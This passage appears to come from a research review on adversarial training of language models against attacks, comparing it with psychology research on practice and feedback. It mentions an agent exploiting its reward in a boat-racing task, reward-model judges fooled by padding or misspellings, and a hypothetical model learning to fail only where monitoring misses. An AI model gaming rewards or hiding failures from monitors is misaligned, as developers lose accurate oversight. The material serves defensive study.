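Even without errors of this kind, a model can learn to pursue the reward instead of what the developer intended. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* includes a boat-racing task in which the agent started with a safe route. When the agent received only the visible reward and no danger signal, it used its reflections on past attempts to find ways to exploit that reward, and its behaviour got worse.

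One remedy is to give the judge adversarial training too. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) searched for responses that a reward model, a model trained to score responses, would get wrong. A language model that usually writes good responses proposed likely next words, and the search chose those that lowered the score, which produced good responses with undeservedly low scores. A similar search using a model that usually writes bad responses found bad ones with high scores. The researchers added corrected examples to the training data and retrained the reward model. On average, it became harder to mislead with padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelled harmful words, and it stayed about as accurate on ordinary responses.

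Judges can also benefit from more detailed feedback. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), judges earned a reward for making the same main arguments as human critics, as long as their verdict was also right. In tests with two small models, these judges did better than judges trained on verdicts alone.

Rewarding a critic only for its effect on another model works less well. In *Critique-RL* (2025), critics rewarded for whether the other model's answer improved became either too reluctant or too eager to find fault, because they had not learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who trains on critiques should therefore check whether the critic's judgments are correct, including on responses that need no correction.

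## Research on human practice and when it stops helping

The case for targeted feedback draws heavily on research on people. A good music teacher spends little time on passages the student already plays well and sets exercises for the ones the student gets wrong. Psychologists have studied practice since the 1890s, and their results support part of this approach. Repetition keeps making people faster, though by smaller amounts each time, and many professionals stop improving once they are competent. It is less clear how far practice aimed at weaknesses explains why some people become much better than others.

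### The Berlin violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) uses the term deliberate practice for activities specially designed to improve a person's current performance. Typically, a teacher diagnoses the student's errors, sets exercises to do between lessons, and decides when the student is ready for harder ones. The student has to concentrate, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks.

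Ericsson and colleagues contrasted deliberate practice with work, where people rely on methods they trust because they need to avoid mistakes, and with play, which has no goal beyond enjoyment. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of which test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred. A developer who generates variants of a rare failure gets a similar advantage over one who waits for it to turn up in random attacks.

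To test the theory, the researchers studied 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors nominated 14 students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The professors also nominated a larger number of good students, from whom the researchers chose ten who were similar to the first group in age and sex. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. All the students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin, then kept a diary for a week.

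| Group | Estimated hours of practice alone by age 18 | Hours of practice alone in the diary week |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 24.3 (average of best and good) |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 24.3 (average of best and good) |
| Music education students | 3,420 | 9.3 |

By their own estimates, ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras had practiced an average of 7,336 hours by age 18, almost the same as the best students. The researchers concluded that the more deliberate practice people do, the better they perform, and that innate talent matters much less than most people assume.

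The estimates depend on memory, and the students' estimates of their practice in a typical current week were 5.2 hours higher than their diaries showed, apparently because they reported what they aimed to do. All three groups overestimated by similar amounts, so this alone would not explain the differences between them. A larger problem is that nobody assigned the students to practise more or less, and those who were improving quickly may have had more reason to practise.

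The study also measured how many hours students practised alone, but not what they did in those hours, so it can't separate the benefit of working on weaknesses from the benefit of simply playing more. Ericsson and colleagues thought a closer look at the practice sessions would probably find differences in quality too.

### Why routine experience stops helping

Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, explained why experience alone often stops producing improvement. People learning to drive or type concentrate at first on avoiding serious mistakes. They often become good enough for everyday purposes in less than 50 hours, and the skill then becomes automatic. It takes little effort, but they lose some control over how they carry it out and find it hard to make deliberate adjustments. More experience of the same kind strengthens their existing habits without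 improving their performance.

Ericsson argued that experts avoid this "arrested development" by seeking out tasks they cannot yet do reliably but can master within hours of concentrated practice. Some of his evidence comes from chess players, whose time spent studying alone was the best predictor of skill. The number of tournament games they had played added very little to the prediction once researchers accounted for study time. He also cited evidence that expert pilots handled real emergencies better if they had already practised the same emergency in a simulator.

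Older experiments suggest that people often settle well below their limits because they lack an incentive to improve or a better method. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years of experience who improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when their employer offered a bonus. In research on memory for strings of digits, one person who only rehearsed the digits hardly improved, while another who found a better way to store and retrieve them improved by over 1,000%.

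In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how physicians' knowledge and quality of care vary with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, every measure got worse with experience, and in another 13 some measures got worse while the rest showed no relationship. Only two found an improvement without a later decline.

Physicians with more years in practice also trained longer ago, and many of the evaluations compared them with current guidelines. A physician who kept doing exactly what was recommended in 1975 would score lower each time the guidelines changed. The results therefore do not show that treating patients makes physicians worse, but they do show that decades of experience are not enough to keep someone up to date, even in a job where they see new cases every day.

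### The power law of practice

Repetition has a more dependable effect on speed. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, give the power law of practice as

T = B × N^(−a),

where T is the time a person takes to do a task, N is the number of times they have done it, B is the time on the first attempt, and a is a constant that describes how quickly they improve. Suppose someone takes 10 seconds on the first attempt and a is 0.3.

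| Attempt | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 seconds |
| 10 | 5.0 seconds |
| 100 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.6 seconds |

Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. The first halving takes nine more attempts, and the last one in the table takes 9,000.

One of the longest practice curves comes from a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match the lights that are on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and response times were still falling after more than 75,000 trials. Rosenbloom and Newell point out that people keep getting faster long after they can do a task "perfectly".

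The researchers attribute the slowdown to the way people learn chunks, which are patterns they treat as single units. Someone who has learned a chunk of three lights can respond to all three at once. Small chunks come up often, so people learn them early. Larger ones save more time but come up less often, and a particular arrangement of all ten lights appears only about once in 1,023 trials. When the researchers simulated a learner that picks up chunks at a constant rate whenever it has the chance, its practice curve also followed a power law.

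### Do individuals follow the law?

In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom compared the power law with an exponential curve on 15 sets of data, and the power law fitted better every time. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, describe how later work challenged this result. They write the two curves as

power: T = α + βN^(−r)

exponential: T = α + βe^(−rN),

where α is the best time the person could ever reach, β is the amount of time they can save through practice, and r is the learning rate. On the exponential curve, every attempt removes the same proportion of whatever time is left to save. On the power curve, that proportion is r/N, so it keeps shrinking.

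Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged the data across people before fitting the curves. Averaging can make exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two people start with the same excess time, and one removes 10% of what remains in each session while the other removes 1%. In the first session, their average excess falls by 5.5%. After 50 sessions, the fast learner has almost no excess left, so the average is falling by only about 1.1% per session. Learning seems to have slowed down a lot, even though each person is still removing the same percentage per session.

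In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted the curves to each person's data separately in 17 data sets and found that the exponential curve fitted better in most cases. Evans and colleagues reanalysed those data sets and one more, using statistical methods that account for how flexible each curve is and allowing for a slow start before the main improvement. An exponential curve with this delay fitted best in a clear majority of tasks.

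The two sides agree that progress slows as people approach their best performance. They disagree about whether each person, with practice, keeps closing the same proportion of the remaining gap or closes a smaller and smaller proportion, as the power law implies. A smooth average also hides periods when a person stops improving for a while and then starts again.

### Plateaus and changes of method

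In the 1890s, Bryan and Harter found that telegraph operators learning Morse code could go for long periods without getting faster. The operators could get past these plateaus by reorganising how they did the task, and Keller showed in 1958 that better training could prevent them.

Gray and Lindstedt looked for the same pattern in individual learners in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017). They reanalysed two classic studies and found plateaus and dips followed by leaps in performance. A dip can happen because a new method is slower or less reliable until the person has practised it. For a third study, they used changepoint analysis, which statistically detects shifts in a series of results, to identify periods when people may have been inventing new methods.

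Destefano and Gray found a similar problem with averages when they studied nine people learning a game. The average curve matched none of the nine, whose individual scores moved in plateaus, dips and leaps. They acknowledge that stress, motivation and the time of day can also make scores fluctuate, so a dip that comes before a leap is hard to tell apart from an ordinary bad week until the leap happens.

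### How much does deliberate practice explain?

In 2014, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies, with about 11,000 participants, to calculate how much of the variation in performance between people was associated with their amount of deliberate practice.

| Field | Variation in performance explained by practice | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
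| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | less than 1% | less than 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.5 is large by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Practice also explained 24% of those differences in predictable activities but only 4% in unpredictable ones. This is relevant to security because attackers try to do what defenders do not expect. However, the example of the pilots who had rehearsed an emergency suggests that practice can still help with unusual events if it covers the right ones.

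These percentages measure the share of the variation between people that practice explains. If every violinist in a study had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, that share would be zero, even if all of them had improved enormously. The analysis therefore counts against the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between experts and everyone else. It is much weaker evidence about how far a given person would improve by practising more, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about a model.

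Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violinist study. Their interviewers did not know which group each violinist belonged to, so the interviewers' expectations could not influence the answers. In the original study, the best violinists had practised for over 10,000 hours by age 20, about 2,500 more than the good ones and 5,000 more than the least accomplished. In the replication, the best and the good violinists had each practised for about 11,000 hours and the least accomplished for about 6,000, so practice time separated only the least accomplished group from the others.

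The replication also came closer to testing targeted practice, because violinists reported teacher-designed practice separately. The amount of teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variation in performance than the amount of practice alone. Violinists may not remember which exercises a teacher gave them ten years earlier, and a good student can work on weaknesses without being told to. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that practice is effective because a teacher designed it.

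Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that the 2014 analysis had defined deliberate practice too broadly by including activities such as group classes, which lack individual goals and immediate feedback. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after they corrected for errors in measuring practice and performance.

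The objection about definitions is reasonable, since a lecture is very different from a lesson with a violin teacher. But 29% is only slightly higher than the 2014 figure for games, and the rise to 61% depends on how unreliable one assumes the original measurements were. Ericsson's own study also counted all solitary practice without checking whether a teacher had designed it, and tightening the definition after a disappointing result makes claims about practice harder to test.

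These studies show that people who have practised more usually perform better in music, games and sports. They provide much weaker evidence that an hour of practice on a known weakness improves performance more than an hour of other demanding practice. To measure that difference, researchers would have to assign people at random to one kind of practice or the other and keep the hours equal.

### Practice after mastery

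In psychology, overlearning is practice that continues after a person can do a task correctly. If someone needs ten attempts to recite a list without a mistake and then recites it ten more times, that is 100% overlearning. The extra attempts can't raise a score that is already perfect, but they may help the person remember the list later.

Driskell, Willis and Copper combined the results of 15 studies in 1992 and found that overlearning improved retention, and that more overlearning improved it further. The benefit faded with time, and they estimated that half would be gone after about 19 days and all of it after five or six weeks.

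People often remember more if they save extra practice for a later session. In 2006, Rohrer and Taylor taught college students to solve a type of maths problem. Some students did ten problems in one session, while others did five and then another five a week later. The two groups scored about the same on a test one week after their last practice. After four weeks, the students who had spread out their practice scored 64% and the others 32%. In a second experiment, students who did nine problems in one session remembered no more than students who did three.

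The best gap between study sessions depends on how long the person needs to remember the material. In 2008, Cepeda and colleagues reported testing more than 1,300 people on facts they had studied twice. The best gap was one or two days for a test a week later and several weeks for a test a year later. As a share of the delay before the test, the best gap fell from 20–40% to 5–10%.

Spacing out practice can make it look less effective than it is, because people forget some of the material between sessions and make more mistakes when they return to it. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that common ideas about how and when to practise were at best incomplete for this reason. Conditions that raise scores during training can leave people retaining less a month later, so Schmidt and Bjork recommended judging training by tests of retention and of transfer to new situations.

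### The 85% calculation

Ericsson advised people to practise tasks just beyond what they can do reliably, but he did not say how often they should fail. In 2019, Wilson, Shenhav, Straccia and Cohen calculated an answer for a simple kind of learner. The learner has to choose between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. It sees a signal of strength Δ mixed with random noise, and its precision β is high when the noise is low. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the learner's accuracy is

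accuracy = Φ(βΔ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. A learner that follows the gradient improves its precision at a rate proportional to the derivative of accuracy with respect to β, which is

Δ × φ(βΔ),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. A very weak signal makes the first factor small, so the learner has little to learn from. A very strong signal makes the second factor small, because the learner is nearly always right already. The product is largest when βΔ = 1, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or about 84%.

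The table compares the speed of learning in this model with p(1 − p), the measure of learnability discussed earlier for reinforcement learning. Each column is relative to its own maximum.

| Accuracy | Speed of learning in the two-choice model | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% |
| 84% | 100% | 53% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 99% | 26% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 4% | 0.4% |

The 84% figure depends on the assumed distribution of noise. With other common distributions, the best accuracy is 82% or 75%. The figure also depends on assuming two equally likely answers, a single kind of difficulty and learning by gradient descent. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on simulated neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion, so their results do not show that people in a classroom learn fastest when they get 15% of questions wrong.

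More generally, precision grows much more slowly when the difficulty never changes. If the trainer keeps adjusting the task so that accuracy stays at 84%, precision grows in proportion to the square root of training time. With a fixed task, it eventually grows only with the square root of the logarithm of training time. Training for 10,000 units of time instead of 100 would then multiply precision by ten with the adjusted task and by about 1.4 with the fixed one.

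### What carries over to adversarial training

The closest parallel is between practice at the edge of a person's ability and training on attacks that sometimes succeed. Ericsson advises against practicing tasks that people can already do or have no hope of mastering soon. In GRPO, the defender gets no training signal from attacks that always succeed or always fail. The calculation by Wilson and colleagues also gives a mathematical reason to expect more from an adaptive attacker than from a fixed attack set, because an adaptive attacker keeps the task difficult as the defender improves.

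However, a developer should not adopt 85% as a target. In the two-choice model, a learner with 50% accuracy is guessing because it can hardly detect the signal. A defender that resists an attack half the time is not guessing, and its responses give GRPO a clear contrast between what to reward and what to penalise. In both calculations, a learner gains very little from a case it gets right 99.9% of the time.

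The power law of practice also has a counterpart in model training. In the earlier example of supervised training with two possible responses, each tenfold fall in the failure rate took about ten times as many steps, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The resemblance is only partial, because the human law usually describes how fast people do a task they already get right, and refusing faster doesn't help a defender.

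The dispute over averages may be more useful to developers. If training fixes one weakness quickly and another slowly, the model's average attack success rate will flatten, as the average of a fast and a slow learner does. A developer who plots the success rate for each class of attack separately can see whether improvement has slowed for all of them or whether one persistent weakness now accounts for most of the failures.

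Overlearning corresponds to replay, since both repeat something the learner can already do in order to keep it. But people forget over days and weeks even if they study nothing similar, while a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. For a model, then, the spacing that matters is the amount of other training between repeats. If the research on spacing carries over, a developer should spread old attacks across later rounds instead of repeating them in a block as soon as the model resists them. DACE, the method with a replay pool, can drop an attack after the defender resists it in two successive rounds, which may be too soon to tell whether the protection lasts.

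A developer could test whether the timing of extra practice matters by using four copies of a model that has just learned to resist a class of attack. The first would get 100 more examples of that class immediately, the second would get the same 100 spread over the next ten rounds, the third would get them all in the last round, and the fourth would get none. All four would also train on the same new attacks, and the fourth would get 100 additional new ones to keep the totals equal. If spacing itself helps, the second copy should resist the old class better than the first. Comparison with the third would show how much of that advantage comes from having seen the old attacks recently.

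Ericsson's explanation of why people stop improving applies less well to language models. People on a plateau act automatically, and they may improve if they start paying attention again. A language model's updates shrink during training because it already resists the attack, and it has no comparable automatic state to leave.

Effort and motivation have no clear counterpart in model training either. The typesetters worked much faster when they could earn a bonus, but multiplying every reward by ten would not change the advantages in GRPO. People also get tired, and Ericsson and colleagues cite research that found practice helped less after two hours a day and hardly at all after four. A developer can train a model around the clock but has to watch for forgetting and overfitting.

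People who get past a plateau by changing their method usually find the new method themselves or learn it from a teacher. In adversarial training, the developer does most of that work and can change the reward, supply demonstrations or bring in a different attacker. When the automated researchers described earlier worked on sycophancy, changing the training method helped far more than giving them a freer choice of data. As with people, a new method may make results worse before it improves them, so a developer should decide in advance how long to try it and how large a temporary rise in the attack success rate to accept.

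## Research on feedback to human learners

Deliberate practice relies on a teacher telling the student what went wrong. Psychologists have found that feedback helps on average but sometimes makes people perform worse. Feedback that explains a mistake tends to help more than a mark or a reward. People have to notice, understand and accept a comment before they can use it, which is only sometimes true of language models. Research on when experience leads to sound judgement applies more directly to adversarial training, because attackers keep changing what the defender has to learn.

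### When feedback lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not. They measured each difference as an effect size,

d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. The average effect was 0.41. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance. The researchers concluded that chance differences between samples could not explain this, and neither could whether the feedback was positive or negative.

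According to one theory, feedback can direct people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, and it becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. For example, a pupil who hears that the decimal point is in the wrong place can move it, but if she hears that she is the weakest in the class, she may spend the next few minutes thinking about that instead.

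*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reproduces results from a version of this analysis with 470 effects. The effects averaged 0.38, and 32% were below zero. The table shows how the average varied with the feedback and the task.

| Feature | Average effect with the feature | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback describes the change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
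| Feedback praises the person's work | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback aims to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback strongly threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task is very complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The low figures for praise and for threats to self-esteem fit the theory, since both direct attention to the person. These figures are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the rows compare different studies. A study that threatened people's self-esteem may also have set them a harder task. Kluger and DeNisi wrote that the effects of task characteristics were still poorly understood.

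### What the feedback is about

Hattie and Timperley sorted classroom feedback into four levels.

| Level | Example for a student writing an essay |
|---|---|
| Task | The essay needs more about the Treaty of Versailles |
| Process | The descriptions need editing so that readers can follow the finer points |
| Self-regulation | The student knows what a good opening contains and should check the first paragraph for it |
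| Self | The student is a great student |

They argue that feedback about the self is the least effective because it contains so little information about the work. Feedback on process and self-regulation helps deep understanding the most. Task feedback is the most common in classrooms and can work very well, but the improvement often does not carry over to other tasks. In one experiment they cite, students improved only on the questions for which they had received feedback.

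Very specific feedback can also discourage people from working out a general method. Simmons and Cope studied children learning to rotate a shape on a screen by typing commands. When the children got immediate feedback on every command, they tended to use trial and error, but when they got less feedback, they developed strategies that addressed more of the problem.

Butler's 1988 experiment more directly supports the idea that attention matters. Students who received only written comments on their work made learning gains, while students who received marks, with or without comments, did not. The students who received both had all the information in the comments, so the marks seem to have interfered with their use of it.

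### How much information helps

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme results lowered the average to 0.48. Some of these results were implausible, such as an effect of 11.98 that an earlier review had credited to one small study of music as a reward. The researchers could not work out how that figure was calculated.

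They then compared three types of feedback.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Right or wrong, with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| The same, with help for students to monitor their own learning | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

An effect of 0.24 would put the average student with feedback ahead of about 59% of students without it, and an effect of 0.99 would raise that to 84%. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. They suggest that students benefit most from learning why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

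The pattern is clear, but the size of the differences is uncertain. Most of the variation remained even among studies of the same type of feedback. Studies with a control group found an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.63 for those that only tested students before and after feedback. Journal articles reported higher average effects than dissertations, probably because journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Estimates have also fallen as methods improved. Hattie and Timperley's earlier average of 0.79 came from combining reviews, some of which may have counted the same studies more than once.

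More detailed feedback can be less effective. In 1985, Kulhavy and colleagues gave students reading passages with multiple-choice questions and varied the detail of the feedback. Students who saw only the correct answer later did better than students who also read why the other options were wrong. The researchers thought the extra text might have helped students remember the wrong answers. Earlier work by Kulhavy had also suggested that feedback does little when the material is unfamiliar, because students have nothing to connect it to and need more teaching first.

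### When experience leads to sound judgement

People also learn from the results of their own decisions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when this produces intuitions that others should trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who made good decisions quickly, and Kahneman much of his studying errors, but they agreed that trustworthy intuitions require an environment predictable enough to learn from and an adequate opportunity to learn.

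Commanders of firefighting crews meet these conditions fairly well. In 1986, Klein and two colleagues found that commanders usually considered only one plan, imagined how it would unfold, and changed it only if they saw a problem. The plan was usually good because the commanders recognised patterns from more than a decade of real and simulated fires. Fires follow physical regularities, and a commander soon sees whether a fire has spread as expected.

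Clinical psychologists did much worse when they forecast how people would behave. In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that mostly compared psychologists' forecasts with simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as a patient's propensity for violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had. Their accuracy means that the outcomes were at least partly predictable. But a psychologist who predicts violence may wait years to learn the outcome, or never learn it.

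The psychologists were also inconsistent. In 1970, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of each clinician's decisions. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same rule every time.

People can feel confident in their judgments even when those judgments are poor. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in this kind of judgment develops only under specifiable conditions.

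*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises a related distinction by the psychologist Robin Hogarth between kind learning environments, which give people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or biased. The article retells Hogarth's story of a physician who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

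### Feedback that learners come to depend on

Even accurate feedback can leave people worse prepared to perform without it. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis to explain this. Frequent feedback steers learners towards the right action during practice, but they may rely on it and never learn to detect their own errors.

Schmidt, Young, Swinnen and Shapiro tested the idea in 1989 with a timed arm movement. One group saw its result after every attempt, and three others saw a summary of their results after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, people who waited longer for feedback generally made larger errors. But when everyone repeated the movement without feedback two days later, the groups that had received longer summaries made smaller errors. Each summary covered every attempt since the previous one, so the groups differed more in when they received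 the information than in how much they received.

The effect does not hold for every skill. In 1998, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found that more frequent feedback helped people learn to use a ski simulator, a more complex task, and that the advantage remained after the feedback stopped. In Kluger and DeNisi's analysis, the average effect was 0.32 for frequent feedback and 0.39 for infrequent feedback, a small difference. The hypothesis gives a good reason to test learners without help, but a weaker reason to think that less feedback is better.

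### Fast feedback in a changing environment

There seems to be no published work that tests these theories of human feedback on models trained to resist attacks. The closest application may be *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), in which Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses Hogarth's distinction to argue that engineers should build kind systems. Without such tests, any comparison with adversarial training has to start from how the training works.

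During training, a defender can face thousands of attacks a day, and a judge scores every response within seconds. Human experts rarely get feedback like this, and a clinical psychologist has far less opportunity to learn. But Kahneman and Klein's other condition, a regular environment, often fails after release. Attackers look for whatever the training missed, so a pattern that held for every training attack may not hold for the next one.

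Training can also distort the evidence, as the physician's hands did. In MAGIC, the self-play method described earlier, the defender's failure rate looked low partly because its attacker had become weaker. Testing the defender against attackers that have never trained with it is one way to check for this.

After release, the developer gets slower and less complete feedback, because people who find a working attack have little reason to report it. Suppose users attack a model 1,000 times, 50 of the attacks succeed, and the monitoring software recognises only ten of those. The developer would measure a success rate of 1% when the real rate was 5%. If the next version learned to fail only in ways the software misses, the measured rate would drop to zero.

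Goldberg's result suggests that part of a judge's error may be inconsistency, which a developer can easily reduce by having the judge score each response several times. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 200, and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three verdicts would be wrong about once in 13,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a response that misleads the judge once may mislead it again. Voting also doesn't help with a type of harm that the judge consistently fails to recognise.

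### What a model has to understand

A pass/fail reward resembles the least informative type of feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' comparison, the one with an average effect of 0.24. It would be a mistake to conclude that such rewards must work badly for models. A student who fails an essay has to guess what to change and then decide to change it. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the software calculates the change directly:

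change in weights = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, A is the advantage and η sets the size of the step. Each weight moves according to how strongly it affects the probability of the response. The model does not have to understand why it failed, and it cannot ignore the result as a student can.

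Pass/fail feedback is still slow for models, mainly because it does not locate the fault, while people have the additional problem of interpreting it.

Written critiques bring back some of that problem because the model has to read them. The parallels with students are closer here. Hübotter and colleagues' method, which relies on the model's reading of the feedback, helped the smallest models little or not at all, as Kulhavy's work on unfamiliar material might suggest. Adding the model's failed attempt to the feedback also lowered accuracy, because the model became more likely to repeat it. Kulhavy and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in students who read about wrong answers. These resemblances suggest that a critique should be short and concentrate on the right response, though the causes may differ.

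The advice to teach before giving feedback also has a counterpart in the demonstrations that developers can use when an attack succeeds every time.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation for harmful feedback is much harder to apply to language models. It depends on people caring about how they look to themselves and others, which has no established counterpart in these models and no term in the formula for updating their weights. Praise or insults in a written critique could still change what a model writes next, because any text in the prompt can affect the response. Such a change would show that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it has self-esteem to protect.

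### Predictions to test on models

Hattie and Timperley's levels of feedback suggest that teaching a model why a response was wrong should help most on attacks that look different from those in training. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model to resist instructions planted in calendar invitations, one on corrected responses alone and the other on the same responses plus a sentence of reasoning about who is allowed to give the assistant instructions. If the prediction is right, both copies should do about equally well on new invitations, and the second should do better on web pages and shared documents. The developer would need about 435 independent attempts against each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 5%, at the 5% significance level.

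The guidance hypothesis predicts that a model trained with constant advice will do worse without it. The agents in *SafeBranch* showed this dependence unless the researchers removed the advice before training, but nobody seems to have tested whether reducing it gradually would work better for a defender. A developer could train four copies of a model and test them all without advice. The first would train with advice in every prompt, and the second with advice in a share of prompts that falls steadily from 100% to zero. The third would have advice in a random half of its prompts throughout, which is the same total as the second, and the fourth would have none. The second copy would have to do better than the third to show that gradual withdrawal helps beyond reducing the total amount of advice, and better than the fourth to justify using advice at all.

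In Kluger and DeNisi's analysis, feedback hardly helped on very complex tasks. The equivalent for a model may be an agent's task with many steps, where a single score gives little information about which step went wrong. A developer could hide the same planted instruction in tasks of three steps and 30 steps, using versions that the model fails equally often at first. The developer would then count how many rollouts it takes to halve the failure rate at each length, and repeat the experiment with feedback that identifies the faulty step. If the longer tasks need more rollouts only because the score does not locate the mistake, most of the difference should disappear.

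The research on wicked environments predicts that a defender's score in training will be a poor guide to its robustness later. To test this, a developer would need to train many defenders, perhaps 20, against different attackers and rank them by their failure rate at the end of training. The developer would then train a new attacker against each defender, using the same amount of computation each time, and rank the defenders again. If the two rankings matched closely, that would count against the prediction. It would also save money, because developers could rely on training scores to choose between defenders. If the rankings differed, the developer could check whether attackers borrowed from the other runs predict the second ranking better, since borrowing them costs much less than training new ones.

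The effect of praise and personal criticism is the easiest to test. A developer could give a model the same critique in four versions: alone, with praise, with criticism of the model itself, and with neutral text of the same length. The model would revise its answer after each version, and separate copies would then train on the revisions. Praise and personal criticism would both tend to make the feedback less useful to a person. If models have no counterpart to self-regard, these additions should do no more harm than the neutral text. If they do more harm, the reason could still be that models learn from human writing, in which harsh criticism often comes before an apology or a more cautious answer. The developer should therefore count refusals of harmless requests, in case the harsher critiques make the model more cautious without making it better at recognising attacks.
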